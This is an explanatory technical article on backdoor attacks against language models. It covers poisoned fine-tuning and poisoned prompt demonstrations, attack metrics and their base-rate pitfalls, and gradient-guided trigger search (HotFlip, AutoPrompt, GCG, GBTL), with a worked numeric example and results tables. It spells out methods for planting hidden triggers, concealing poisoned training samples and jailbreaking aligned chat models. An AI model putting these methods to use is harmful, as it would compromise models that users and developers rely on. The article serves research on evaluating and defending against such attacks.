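# Optimised triggers and poisoned demonstrations in backdoor attacks on language models

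## What a backdoor in a language model is and how its strength is measured

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden rule that makes the model give an output chosen by an attacker, called the target output, whenever its input contains a certain signal, called the trigger. Otherwise, the model behaves normally. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard example of a classifier that accurately labels film reviews as positive or negative, except that it labels any review containing the rare string "cf" as negative.

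Most organisations adapt a large language model or dataset that somebody else has published instead of training a model from scratch. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this can introduce a backdoor, through poisoned public datasets and through public models that already contain one. The survey groups triggers by level of language, from an altered character or an inserted word or sentence to a sentence structure, a topic, or a style such as mock-Shakespearean English. Early attacks on text classifiers aimed to produce a wrong label. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for models that write free text, also planted backdoors that made a model refuse harmless requests, comply with harmful ones, or slant what it wrote about a chosen subject.

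*BadNL* (2020), an early study of backdoors in text classifiers, judged an attack by how often the trigger produced the target label and how well the model kept its normal behaviour on clean text. Zhao and colleagues add that triggered text should not look odd, and that a good attack should work across datasets, tasks and model designs. These aims conflict, and much of the research on stronger backdoors tries to make the trigger succeed more often without giving up the other aims.

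### Adversarial inputs, poisoned data and backdoors

In an adversarial attack, also known as an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a finished model until the model gets it wrong, exploiting a weakness that comes from ordinary training. In plain data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data, which causes either a general loss of accuracy or errors on a few inputs picked in advance. Nothing has to be added to those inputs when the model is used. A backdoor attack requires some control over both training, to teach the model a rule, and the input at the time of use, to trigger that rule. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, uses this requirement to distinguish backdoors from the other two attacks, and finds no other attack in the literature that needs both kinds of control.

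Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) make the distinction slightly differently in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*. In their account, the backdoor attacker controls the training process but not what happens when the model is used. The two accounts are compatible because either the attacker or a user can put the trigger into the input. If the trigger is a topic, such as a particular company, an innocent user can activate the backdoor by discussing it.

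Backdoors and adversarial attacks are harder to separate than these definitions imply. If a search selects a string of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) because it pushes a model toward one answer, the string may also push a clean copy of the model toward that answer. Part of the apparent backdoor is then an adversarial attack. Shen and colleagues hold that an error counts toward a backdoor's strength only if the planted rule caused it. Checking this requires running the same triggered inputs through a model that nobody has attacked.

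### Planting the rule by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. The attacker mixes ordinary examples with poisoned samples, which contain the trigger and have the target output as their answer. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ELBA-Bench*, write the attacker's aim as a joint loss, a single quantity that training drives down:

$$\Delta\theta^* = \arg\min_{\Delta\theta}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(f_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(x),\,y_c\big) + \lambda\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}\big(f_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(x\oplus\tau),\,y_t\big)\Big]$$

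Here $f$ is the model, $\theta$ its original weights and $\Delta\theta$ the change that fine-tuning makes to them. The input is $x$ and its correct answer is $y_c$; $x\oplus\tau$ is the same input with the trigger $\tau$ added, and $y_t$ is the target output. The first term, the task loss, is large when the model does badly on clean inputs. The second, the backdoor loss, is large when the model fails to give the target output on triggered inputs. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the backdoor loss counts relative to the task loss. If $\lambda$ is zero, the result is an ordinary fine-tuned model. If it is very high, the second term outweighs the first, and the model may learn to give the target output for every input, which minimises the backdoor loss but makes the model useless as a classifier.

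Zhao and colleagues write the same objective with the two terms weighted equally. An attacker who only adds poisoned samples to a public dataset cannot set $\lambda$, but influences the balance through the number of samples, which can be small. Li and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests by training it on 400 triggered requests with harmful answers and 400 untriggered ones with safe answers. Cutting the poisoned samples to 100 lowered the success of their simplest attack only from 87.88% to 82.71%.

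Liu and colleagues study only parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), which leaves the original model fixed and trains a small set of added weights. The usual method, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix $W_0$ with $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices with far fewer entries in total than $W_0$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 LoRA update trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Since only $B$ and $A$ are trained, they contain the whole backdoor.

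The control an attacker needs depends on how the poisoned model reaches its victim. ELBA-Bench assumes a strong attacker, who can alter parameters during fine-tuning and knows both the algorithm and which parameters it updates. This fits someone who trains a model themselves and uploads it to a public site such as Hugging Face, the case Li and colleagues consider. An attacker who instead poisons a dataset that others will train on needs less access but has less control. Liu and colleagues leave out attacks on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, reasoning that outsiders can seldom reach its data.

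### Planting the rule in the prompt

The second route leaves the weights alone. Language models can pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, an ability known as in-context learning, and an attacker can use those examples to teach the rule on the spot. Liu and colleagues write the poisoned sequence as

$$\mathcal{D}_p = (x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_k,y_k)\oplus(x_{k+1}\oplus\tau,\,y_t),\dots,(x_n\oplus\tau,\,y_t)$$

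The first $k$ examples are clean demonstrations, which have no trigger and give the right answer. They are meant to keep the model accurate when no trigger appears. The remaining $n-k$ are poisoned demonstrations, which contain the trigger and the target output. ELBA-Bench also calls these adversarial demonstrations. Instead of using examples, an attacker can write an attack prompt, which is instruction text that states or implies the trigger rule. The attacker can also place poisoned passages in a database from which the model fetches its context.

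Liu and colleagues describe the attacker as activating a backdoor that already exists, which is hard to reconcile with their formula. In the formula, a triggered input gets the correct answer if it arrives alone and the target output only if $\mathcal{D}_p$ comes before it. The rule is therefore in the prompt, and a user who opens a fresh session with a clean prompt is safe from it. A fine-tuned backdoor is stored in the weights, so everyone who downloads them gets it. NIST's definition requires control of training data, so the prompt version may not qualify as a backdoor. Researchers still call it one because it looks the same from outside, with the model answering normally except when the trigger appears, when it gives the attacker's answer.

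The attacker here needs to write or alter the text that precedes the user's input, and somebody must still supply the trigger. The attacker does not have to train the model or have access to its weights, so the method can be used against closed commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.

### The measures

The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the target output. Clean accuracy (CACC) is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants both to be high. Papers differ on whether ASR includes test inputs that already belonged to the target class before the trigger was added. *BITE* (2022), a study of trigger words in text classifiers, and *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) exclude them, while the formula in Zhao and colleagues' survey simply divides by the number of triggered test samples.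 Zhou and colleagues list a separate "label flip rate" that excludes the target class, but Zhao and colleagues use that name as a synonym for ASR. The same ASR in two papers can therefore measure different things.

The measure also changes for open-ended tasks. For arithmetic word problems, Liu and colleagues define ASR as the share of answers that contain the attacker's extra reasoning step, and ASRt as the share that end in the attacker's final answer. One attack on GPT-3.5 had an ASR of 79.39% and an ASRt of 58.02%.

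The false trigger rate (FTR) measures how often a near-miss of the trigger still activates the backdoor. A high FTR means the model has learned an imprecise version of the trigger. On a Twitter classification task, CBA, a composite attack whose trigger has several parts, reached an ASR of 100% and a CACC of 92.5% on Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but its FTR was 99%, so the model reacted to almost anything resembling the trigger. GBTL, an attack that finds its trigger by a gradient-guided search, had an FTR of 8.75% on the same task and model, not far above the 6.5% of clean inputs that the GBTL-backdoored model misclassified. A related measure is how often ordinary inputs activate the backdoor by accident. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) ran 5,000 general-purpose queries through backdoored models and found accidental activation rates of 0.8% to 1.2% with a one-word trigger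 and 0.2% to 0.3% with a two-word trigger. This second measure matters more if the concern is accidental discovery by users, and the FTR matters more if the concern is a defender who probes with variants of the trigger.

The performance drop rate expresses the loss on clean inputs as a fraction of what the model could do before:

$$\text{drop rate} = 1-\frac{\text{CACC}_{\text{attacked}}}{\text{CACC}_{\text{unattacked}}}$$

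One prompt attack cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 57.25% to 4.58%, a drop rate of 92%. This ratio is misleading when the model's original accuracy is low. Under the same attack, the 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, an open chat model, rose from 6.78% to 8.47% on a harder mathematics set, which is a gain of under two percentage points but almost 25% by the same formula.

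Perplexity change is a measure of stealth. The perplexity of a text is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a language model, commonly the small and old GPT-2, assigns to its tokens, so predictable text has low perplexity. The difference between an input's perplexity with and without the trigger shows how much the trigger stands out. Defenders also use perplexity, in a filter called ONION that deletes words whose removal makes a sentence more fluent. The filter works against odd inserted tokens but, as Shen and colleagues note, fails against triggers that consist of a writing style. Perplexity covers only the input. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), a study of image classifiers, distinguishes traces that an attack leaves in the input, in the model's internal features and in its parameters, and warns that an attack can look stealthy by one measure while leaving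 conspicuous marks elsewhere. In tables on defences, perplexity often measures the repaired model's general quality instead, as it does in BackdoorLLM.

### The base rate

A high ASR alone does not show that a model has a backdoor. For example, if a test set has 100 positive and 100 negative film reviews and the target label is "negative", a model that answers "negative" to everything gets half of the clean reviews right, for a CACC of 50%. It also gives the target label on every triggered review, for an ASR of 100%. This model has no backdoor in any useful sense, because the trigger makes no difference to its answers.

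If the trigger has no effect on an unattacked model with 95% accuracy on both classes, the model answers "negative" on 95 of the 100 truly negative reviews and, by mistake, on 5 of the 100 positive ones. Counting all 200 triggered reviews gives an ASR of 100/200, or 50%. The result would be 50% at any accuracy, as long as the model errs equally often on the two classes. If the count leaves out the reviews that were already negative, the same model has an ASR of 5%.

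The unattacked models in BackdoorLLM behave as this arithmetic predicts. On sentiment classification, four unattacked models had an ASR of 51.10% to 56.72% with the trigger and 52.15% to 58.72% without it. The baseline falls as the number of classes grows, to a quarter with four balanced classes and a fourteenth with fourteen. This explains some otherwise puzzling figures in ELBA-Bench. BadNets, the oldest and simplest attack in the set, had an ASR of 51.50% and 54.00% on two two-class datasets with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 27.38% on a four-class news dataset and 7.93% on the fourteen-class DBpedia. Each figure is just above one divided by the number of classes. Most likely, the count included inputs already in the target class and the attack had almost no effect. The composite attack turned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 into a constant classifier on a set of text messages, with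 a CACC of exactly 50.00% and an ASR of 100%.

If a paper computes ASR over all triggered inputs in a balanced set with $K$ classes, including inputs already in the target class, a reader can estimate the share of other-class inputs that the attack converted as $(K\cdot\text{ASR}-1)/(K-1)$. This assumes that inputs from the target class keep their label. With two classes, a published ASR of 81.5% gives an estimate of 63%.

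The correction for class balance does not remove every false success, because a trigger can mislead a model that has no backdoor. Shen and colleagues tested an attack that uses writing style as its trigger by giving the restyled test sentences to models trained only on clean data. On film reviews rewritten as poetry, the clean model gave the target label 79.45% of the time, against 93.35% for the poisoned one. On a hate-speech dataset the figures were 88.55% and 90.04%, so the backdoor accounted for almost none of the apparent success. Rewriting had made some text unlike the training data (they flagged 21.1% of the triggered reviews for this) and had sometimes changed a sentence's meaning, so that the "wrong" label was right. When the trigger was an inserted word, the rates were 8.92% on the clean model and 100% on the poisoned one. Shen and colleagues propose reporting the difference between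 the two rates, which they call the attack success rate difference (ASRD). This comparison should matter for triggers found by search, since the search selects them for their effect on a model.

BackdoorLLM's results for BadNets show how much the baseline matters. The last column is a difference calculated from the published rates.

| Task | Model | Unattacked ASR, trigger present | ASR after BadNets, trigger present | Difference |
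|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sentiment label | Llama 2 7B | 53.66% | 100.00% | 46.34 points |
| Refusing harmless requests | Llama 2 7B | 0.21% | 94.50% | 94.29 points |
| Complying with harmful requests | Llama 2 13B | 15.79% | 90.91% | 75.12 points |
| Complying with harmful requests | Mistral 7B | 83.21% | 89.80% | 6.59 points |

All four attacks have an ASR near or above 90%, but the one with a perfect score gained less than half as much as the refusal attack below it. Mistral, an open model with weak safety training, complied with most harmful requests even before the attack. After the attack, it complied with 57.92% of those without the trigger, fewer than before, presumably because the clean half of the attacker's data consisted of safe answers. The trigger raises this rate by about 32 points to 89.80%, which is less than 7 points above the original model's rate. The first difference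 measures the effect of the trigger and the second the effect of the whole attack, and the ASR alone shows neither.

### ELBA-Bench and its two claims

ELBA-Bench, which Liu and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2025, is the broadest attempt so far to run both kinds of attack under one set of rules. It covers 12 attacks, 18 datasets and 12 models (though its description of the set-up names 13) in over 1,300 experiments, compared with 8 attacks and about 200 experiments in BackdoorLLM. Seven of the attacks use PEFT and five work without fine-tuning. The tasks include sorting news by topic, arithmetic, question answering, and generating harmful text and faulty code, and the metrics include CACC, ASR, FTR and the change in perplexity. The main classification table has no row for an unattacked model, so readers have to work out the baseline from the CACC beside each ASR and the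 number of classes.

The paper claims that PEFT attacks generalise well across datasets and that optimised triggers, which are found by a search that minimises a loss, boost robustness. It also claims that optimisation fitted to the task, or attack prompts, together with clean and adversarial demonstrations, can raise attack success while preserving performance on clean samples.

In the first claim, Liu and colleagues use "robustness" to mean that triggers keep working across different data distributions. In security, the word usually means that an attack survives a defender who filters inputs or retrains the model, and they concede that the benchmark lacks solid support for defences. The second claim joins several techniques with "or" and "along with", so a good result for the combination does not show which technique produced it. The claim also covers both higher ASR and unharmed CACC,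 so an experiment supports it only if it shows both on the same model and dataset.

Another reservation is that the models tested (Llama 2, Vicuna, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3) were all several generations old by late 2026. Backdoors still work, since *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* reports an ASR above 94% in every configuration it tried, on models that include OpenAI's more recent open-weight gpt-oss-20b, with a loss of under 1% on a general test of chat quality. It is much less certain that the techniques still rank in the same order.

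## How trigger tokens are found by optimisation

To find an optimised trigger, an attacker defines a loss that is small when the model gives the target output, and runs a program to search for the token with the smallest loss. Fine-tuning then strengthens the model's existing tendency to give that output in response to the token. An attacker who instead picks a rare string such as "cf" relies on fine-tuning to create the link between the trigger and the output.

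### Why text is hard to optimise

An attacker targeting an image classifier can compute how the loss responds to each pixel and shift every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Text can't be adjusted this gradually, because a model reads tokens from a fixed list, which has 32,000 entries in Llama 2, and a token can only be swapped for another entry. Trying every possible trigger is practical only for very short triggers. In a trigger of 20 tokens, there are about 640,000 ways to change a single token, and measuring the effect of each takes a forward pass, which is one run of the model on one input.

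A language model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in all later calculations. *Patronus* (2025), a defence that recovers hidden triggers from suspect models, identifies this lookup as the obstacle to optimisation. Picking a row from a table has no derivative, so information about the loss cannot flow back to the choice of token. *ADAPT* (2026), a method for finding text that activates chosen features inside a model, describes the usual solution. The program writes the token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else, and multiplies it by the table of embeddings. The result is the same row, but multiplication has a derivative. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how the loss depends on each weight, then gives a derivative for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

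These numbers estimate what would happen to the loss if one token replaced another:

$$\mathcal{L}(w') \approx \mathcal{L}(w) + (\mathbf{e}_{w'}-\mathbf{e}_{w})^{\top}\,\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_w}\mathcal{L}$$

Here $w$ is the current token, $w'$ is a possible replacement, $\mathbf{e}_w$ and $\mathbf{e}_{w'}$ are their embeddings, and $\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_w}\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the current embedding. The current token's term is the same for every candidate, so ranking the candidates requires only the dot product of each candidate's embedding with the gradient.

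The formula assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate between the two embeddings. That is nearly true for a tiny step but can be badly wrong for a jump between two words. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) calls the gradient "by no means an accurate estimation" of the loss after a swap. Search programs therefore use the estimates only to choose which tokens to test. They run the model on each of the tokens with the best estimates, put the one with the lowest measured loss into the trigger, then compute a new gradient and repeat.

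### From character swaps to greedy coordinate gradient search

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the gradient estimate to mislead classifiers that read text one character at a time. It ranked every possible character swap with one forward and one backward pass, whereas testing each swap directly would need a separate forward pass. It relied on these estimates without re-testing a shortlist. On a news classifier, it needed to change only 4.18% of the characters on average to cause an error. It was much less successful with whole words. When each replacement had to preserve the meaning of the sentence, it could fool a sentiment classifier on only 2% of the sentences the classifier had got right.

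A HotFlip attack fits a single input, but a trigger has to work on any input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, therefore averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs and searched for one short string that lowered the loss on all of them:

$$\arg\min_{t}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y},\,f(t;x))\big]$$

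In this objective, $f$ is the model, $t$ is the string placed in front of the input $x$, $\tilde{y}$ is the target label, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs from the dataset $\mathcal{T}$. The search excluded words that express sentiment, since it could otherwise return "awful". Three unrelated words cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. One word cut it to 46%, and ten words to 13%. The classifier had not been poisoned, so the added words alone caused the drop.

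In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used the search harmlessly, to find prompts that draw out what a model already knows. They had a model fill in a blank after each film review and searched for a few extra tokens, the same for all reviews, that made words for the correct label more likely. At each step, their program tested the $k$ tokens with the best estimates, using one forward pass for each. It shortlisted the tokens on one batch of reviews and chose among them on another, which guards against tokens that suit only the first batch. With no change to its weights, RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, reached 91.4% accuracy with the prompt that the search found and 85.2% with a hand-written one. The best tokens were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which a person would be unlikely to write.

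*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG) and used it to make chat models comply with requests they would normally refuse. While AutoPrompt picks one position in the string and tests replacements there, GCG shortlists replacement tokens for every position, uses forward passes to test a random sample of single swaps from all the shortlists, and makes the best one.

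In the published experiments, GCG and AutoPrompt each adjusted 20 tokens over 500 steps, with shortlists of 256 replacements per token and 512 tests per step. GCG therefore tested about a tenth of its 5,120 shortlisted swaps at each step, and less than 0.1% of the 640,000 possible ones. It made the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model produce an exact target string in 57% of cases, against 3% for AutoPrompt. On Vicuna, GCG succeeded in 88% of cases and AutoPrompt in 25%. The tests take nearly all of the computation, because the gradient needs only one forward and one backward pass per step.

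### The search enters data poisoning

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) chose the trigger by hand and used gradient-guided token swaps to write the poisoned training samples. They wanted a sentiment classifier to answer "positive" when a text contained the title of a James Bond film. None of the poisoned samples contained any part of the title, so a defender who noticed the strange behaviour could not find them by searching the data for that phrase.

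The calculation is harder than in a plain trigger search because a training sample affects the model only through training. Done exactly, the attacker would have to train a new model for each candidate sample and then measure its loss on triggered reviews. Wallace and colleagues replaced the whole training run with one step of gradient descent:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta}\,L(\theta;\,C\cup P)$$

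Here $\theta$ is the current weights, $\theta'$ is the weights after the step, $\eta$ is the step size, and $L$ is the training loss on the clean samples $C$ and the poisoned samples $P$ together. They then computed how changing each token of a poisoned sample would affect the loss on triggered reviews, measured with the weights $\theta'$. Because this approximation "may be loose", they tested the 50 best candidate tokens at each position. They also averaged the gradients over several models from different training runs, since the attacker would not know the victim's weights.

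With 50 of these concealed samples among 67,439 training examples, the classifier labelled 49% of the negative reviews containing the film title as positive. Its ordinary accuracy fell from 94.8% to 94.7%. With 50 samples that openly contained the title, the success rate was 100%, so concealing the title roughly halved it.

### Gradient-guided backdoor trigger learning

Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, search for the trigger itself. They call their method gradient-guided backdoor trigger learning (GBTL), and aim it at instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and answers. Its objective is

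$$\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(\{I;\,x+\delta\}),\,y_T\big)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $I$ the instruction, $x$ the query, $\delta$ the trigger at the end of the query, $y_T$ the target output and $\Delta$ the set of possible triggers, which can be the whole vocabulary. In a sentiment task, $I$ asks whether a review is positive or negative, $x$ is the review and $y_T$ is "positive". The attack then runs as follows.

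1. The attacker appends a starting trigger to a batch of $N$ queries, all with the same instruction.
2. A forward and a backward pass on these queries give the gradient of the loss at the trigger's position, combined over the batch.
3. The program ranks the vocabulary by the estimated loss and keeps the $k$ best tokens.
4. It draws a random subset of $b$ candidates from them. Qiang and colleagues do this to save computation, and also to vary the search, so that it does not settle too early on a mediocre trigger.
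5. It runs the model on every pairing of a candidate with a query, $b\times N$ forward passes in all, and adopts the candidate with the lowest loss as the new trigger.
6. After repeating steps 2 to 5, the attacker appends the final trigger to 40 of 4,000 training examples, which is 1%, and the model goes through fine-tuning on the mixed data.

The fifth step selects the candidate with the lowest loss, because the loss measures distance from the target output. The survey by Zhou and colleagues mistakenly says that this step selects the candidate that maximises the loss.

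The search uses gradients, so the attacker must be able to compute them on the victim model or on one similar enough that the trigger also works on the victim. Qiang and colleagues call this a grey-box setting. In practice, it fits models with downloadable weights and excludes commercial models that return only text. Qiang and colleagues applied the trigger they had found on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 directly to the 13-billion-parameter version, so the attacker may not need gradients from the exact model under attack.

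GBTL's objective uses the model before poisoning and has no term for the effect of fine-tuning. The method therefore finds a good adversarial trigger for the unpoisoned model, on the assumption that it will also be a good trigger to train on. The 2020 poisoning attack included a training step in its calculation, which took much more computation. P-Trojan, a later attack from *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), also takes training into account, by choosing tokens that should preserve the backdoor as the model is trained further.

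GBTL's triggers are usually a single token, which weakens the case for using gradients. GCG's advantage over AutoPrompt comes from comparing swaps at different positions, and that advantage disappears when the trigger has only one position. Qiang and colleagues reject an exhaustive search of the vocabulary as infeasible, but for one token and ten queries, testing all 32,000 entries in Llama 2's vocabulary would take 320,000 forward passes, not many more than the 256,000 in a standard GCG run. The gradient still saves a lot of computation, and it is essential for longer triggers because the number of combinations grows exponentially with length.

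### One step of the search with invented numbers

Suppose the target output is "positive" and the batch contains three negative reviews, of a thriller, a comedy and a documentary. The loss on each review is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to "positive". With the current trigger, "the", the losses are 2.4, 3.0 and 2.7. Their average is 2.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 7%.

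To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses embeddings with only two numbers. The embedding of "the" is (0.1, 0.2), and the average gradient over the three reviews is (−2, 1). The vocabulary contains four possible replacements. For "lantern", with embedding (0.6, 0.0), the estimated change in loss is $(0.6-0.1)\times(-2) + (0.0-0.2)\times 1 = -1.2$. The other estimates are calculated the same way.

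| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated average loss | Measured: thriller | Measured: comedy | Measured: documentary | Measured average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lantern" | (0.6, 0.0) | 1.5 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| "verdict" | (0.4, −0.1) | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| "mostly" | (0.2, 0.0) | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| "window" | (0.0, 0.3) | 3.0 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

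With a shortlist of three, the program drops "window" and tests each remaining candidate on all three reviews, which takes nine forward passes. "Lantern" ranked first by gradient, but its measured average loss is 2.3, because it works very well on the thriller and slightly raises the loss on the other two reviews. "Verdict" has the lowest average loss, 1.6, so it becomes the new trigger and raises the probability of "positive" to about 20%. If the batch had contained only the thriller, the program would have chosen "lantern" (a loss of 0.9, against 1.4 for "verdict"), and the attacker would have had a trigger that fails on most reviews.

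The example also shows that the search can miss the best token. If the true average loss for "window" were 1.2, it would be the best of the four, but the program would not test it at this step because its estimate was poor. The next step starts from "verdict" with a new gradient, which may or may not put "window" on the shortlist.

### Why an optimised trigger should help

Fine-tuning lowers the loss in small steps, so a trigger that starts with a lower loss needs a smaller reduction. Suppose an unpoisoned model gives "positive" a 1% chance on a negative review ending in "cf", and a 30% chance on the same review ending in an optimised token. The losses are 4.6 and 1.2. For the model to answer "positive", the chance has to exceed a half, which means a loss below 0.7. Fine-tuning must therefore cut the loss by 3.9 for "cf" but by only 0.5 for the optimised token.

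Fine-tuning also has few steps in which to make this cut. In Qiang and colleagues' experiments, with 4,000 examples, batches of 32 and two passes, the model is updated 250 times and poisoned samples appear 80 times in total. They describe their attack as clean-label, meaning that the poisoned samples keep their correct answers, so the trigger would be added to reviews that really are positive. The model can classify these correctly from the words of the review, so each one produces a small loss and a small update, and the trigger becomes linked to "positive" only slowly. A token that already raises the chance of "positive" should need less of this learning.

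There is also a good argument for using a rare string such as "cf" instead of an optimised trigger. It has hardly any meaning to the model and hardly ever appears in clean training examples, so those examples rarely contradict the rule that the poisoned samples teach. GBTL's trigger for film reviews was the ordinary word "options", which has other associations and can appear in both positive and negative reviews.

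An optimised trigger may also succeed by changing what the input means. In Massive, a dataset of requests to a voice assistant, the model sorts each request into one of 18 domains, such as news or email. Qiang and colleagues' target output was "email", and in their published example a question about an award-winning film ends with the word "messages". A person might also be unsure how to classify that request. Shen and colleagues found the same problem with restyled text.

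Qiang and colleagues report the unpoisoned models' accuracy only on clean queries, so their results do not show how much of the trigger's effect came from fine-tuning. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, tested a hand-picked phrase, "tell me seriously", on both clean and poisoned models. With the phrase added, a clean fine-tuned model mislabelled 9.87% of negative film reviews as positive and a poisoned one mislabelled 99.23%, so most of the effect came from the poisoning.

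### Results against fixed triggers

Qiang and colleagues compared GBTL with four other triggers, each in 40 poisoned samples. One was the fixed token "cf". Another was a word, such as "notably", that ChatGPT suggested when they asked it for a suffix that would make sentiment models answer "positive". The other two were rewrites of the whole text, one in a biblical style and one in a fixed sentence structure. They attacked the two smaller Llama 2 models and two sizes of Flan-T5, a Google model with separate components for reading input and writing answers.

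They report a performance drop rate, but use the term for the loss of accuracy on triggered inputs, so a high value here is good for the attacker. The rate for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on SST-2, a set of film reviews, shows how it works. After the GBTL attack, the model labelled 100% of the triggered positive reviews and 16.1% of the triggered negative ones correctly, an average of 58.05%. The unattacked model scored 99.2% and 96.5%, an average of 97.85%. The drop rate is

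$$1-\frac{58.05}{97.85} = 40.7\%$$

A perfect attack would make the model answer "positive" to every input. Average accuracy would then be 50% and the drop rate 48.9%, so a drop rate of 40.7% is about 83% of the maximum.

| Model | SST-2: GBTL | SST-2: "cf" | SST-2: ChatGPT's word | Massive: GBTL | Massive: "cf" | Massive: ChatGPT's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 40.7% | 47.3% | 19.9% | 82.1% | 57.9% | 85.6% |
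| Llama 2 13B | 47.2% | 39.8% | 38.4% | 81.3% | 55.7% | 82.1% |
| Flan-T5 3B | 47.6% | −1.18% | 0.05% | 65.7% | 2.85% | 1.31% |
| Flan-T5 11B | 54.6% | 0.00% | −2.00% | 76.0% | 0.21% | 6.76% |

Qiang and colleagues conclude that GBTL produces the highest drop rates. It does so in eight of the twelve comparisons, which include a second set of film reviews called Rotten Tomatoes. All four exceptions are on Llama 2, and three are on the 7-billion-parameter version, which they used for the search. On SST-2, this version classified only 3.1% of negative reviews correctly with "cf", against 16.1% with GBTL. On Rotten Tomatoes, its drop rate was 44.8% with "cf" and 34.8% with GBTL.

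The test sets had 500 examples, so the gap on SST-2 is too large to be due to chance in the choice of test reviews. ChatGPT's word also did better on Massive with both Llama 2 models, but by 3.2 points of accuracy on the smaller model and 0.8 on the larger, which could be chance. The published figures don't include a range over repeated runs, so it is hard to know how much they would change with a different draw of 40 poisoned samples.

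The results reverse on Flan-T5. "cf" had no effect on the 11-billion-parameter model, which labelled triggered reviews exactly as accurately as the unattacked model labelled clean ones. GBTL reached a drop rate of 54.6%, above the 48.5% that a perfect attack could reach on that model. The excess comes from positive reviews, where accuracy fell from 98.0% to 80.6%. These errors do not help an attacker who wants the answer "positive". If accuracy on positive reviews had stayed at 98.0%, the drop rate would have been 45.6%, which is still strong because the model got only 7.5% of negative reviews right.

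The drop rate has the same flaw on Massive, where it counts every wrong domain, not only "email". For arithmetic word problems, Qiang and colleagues switched to ASR. GBTL did much better than the other attacks on both Llama 2 models, although the unattacked models solved only 28.33% and 34.42% of the problems.

GBTL poisoning barely changed accuracy on clean reviews. The poisoned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 98.4% on clean positive reviews and 96.1% on clean negative ones, within a point of the unattacked model. The clearest exception was the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5, whose accuracy on clean negative reviews fell from 94.5% to 88.9%. Qiang and colleagues describe the poisoned models' behaviour on clean text as completely normal, which is too generous for this model. Its accuracy on clean negative reviews was 96.1% after poisoning with "cf", but "cf" failed to plant a backdoor in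 it.

The reason "cf" fails on Flan-T5 is unclear, but it may be that Google had already tuned the model on a large collection of language tasks. If the model was already confident about sentiment, correctly labelled poisoned samples would have produced almost no loss, so it would have learned almost nothing about a meaningless token. A trigger that changed the model's output before fine-tuning would then have had the advantage that the theory predicts.

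Fixed triggers can still work on this family of models. Raghuram and colleagues used Flan-T5-small, with 80 million parameters, and their hand-picked phrase succeeded 99.23% of the time after they poisoned 5% of the positive training reviews, or 181 samples. They used a far smaller model, a three-word trigger and more than four times as many poisoned samples as Qiang and colleagues, so it is unclear which difference mattered. The number of samples is a likely explanation. When Qiang and colleagues raised the number of poisoned samples from 40 to 60, the share of triggered negative reviews that the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 still classified correctly fell from 7.5% to 2.1%. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 it fell from 16.1% to 10.9%, still well above the 3.1% that "cf" had reached with 40.

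These results suggest that optimisation helps when a fixed trigger would fail, most likely because the model resists it or the attacker can add only a few poisoned samples. When a fixed token already works on nearly every input, a search has little room to improve on it and can produce a worse trigger. The main benefit of optimisation in these experiments was consistency. GBTL's drop rate on SST-2 was at least 40.7% on all four models, while that of "cf" ranged from slightly below zero to 47.3%.

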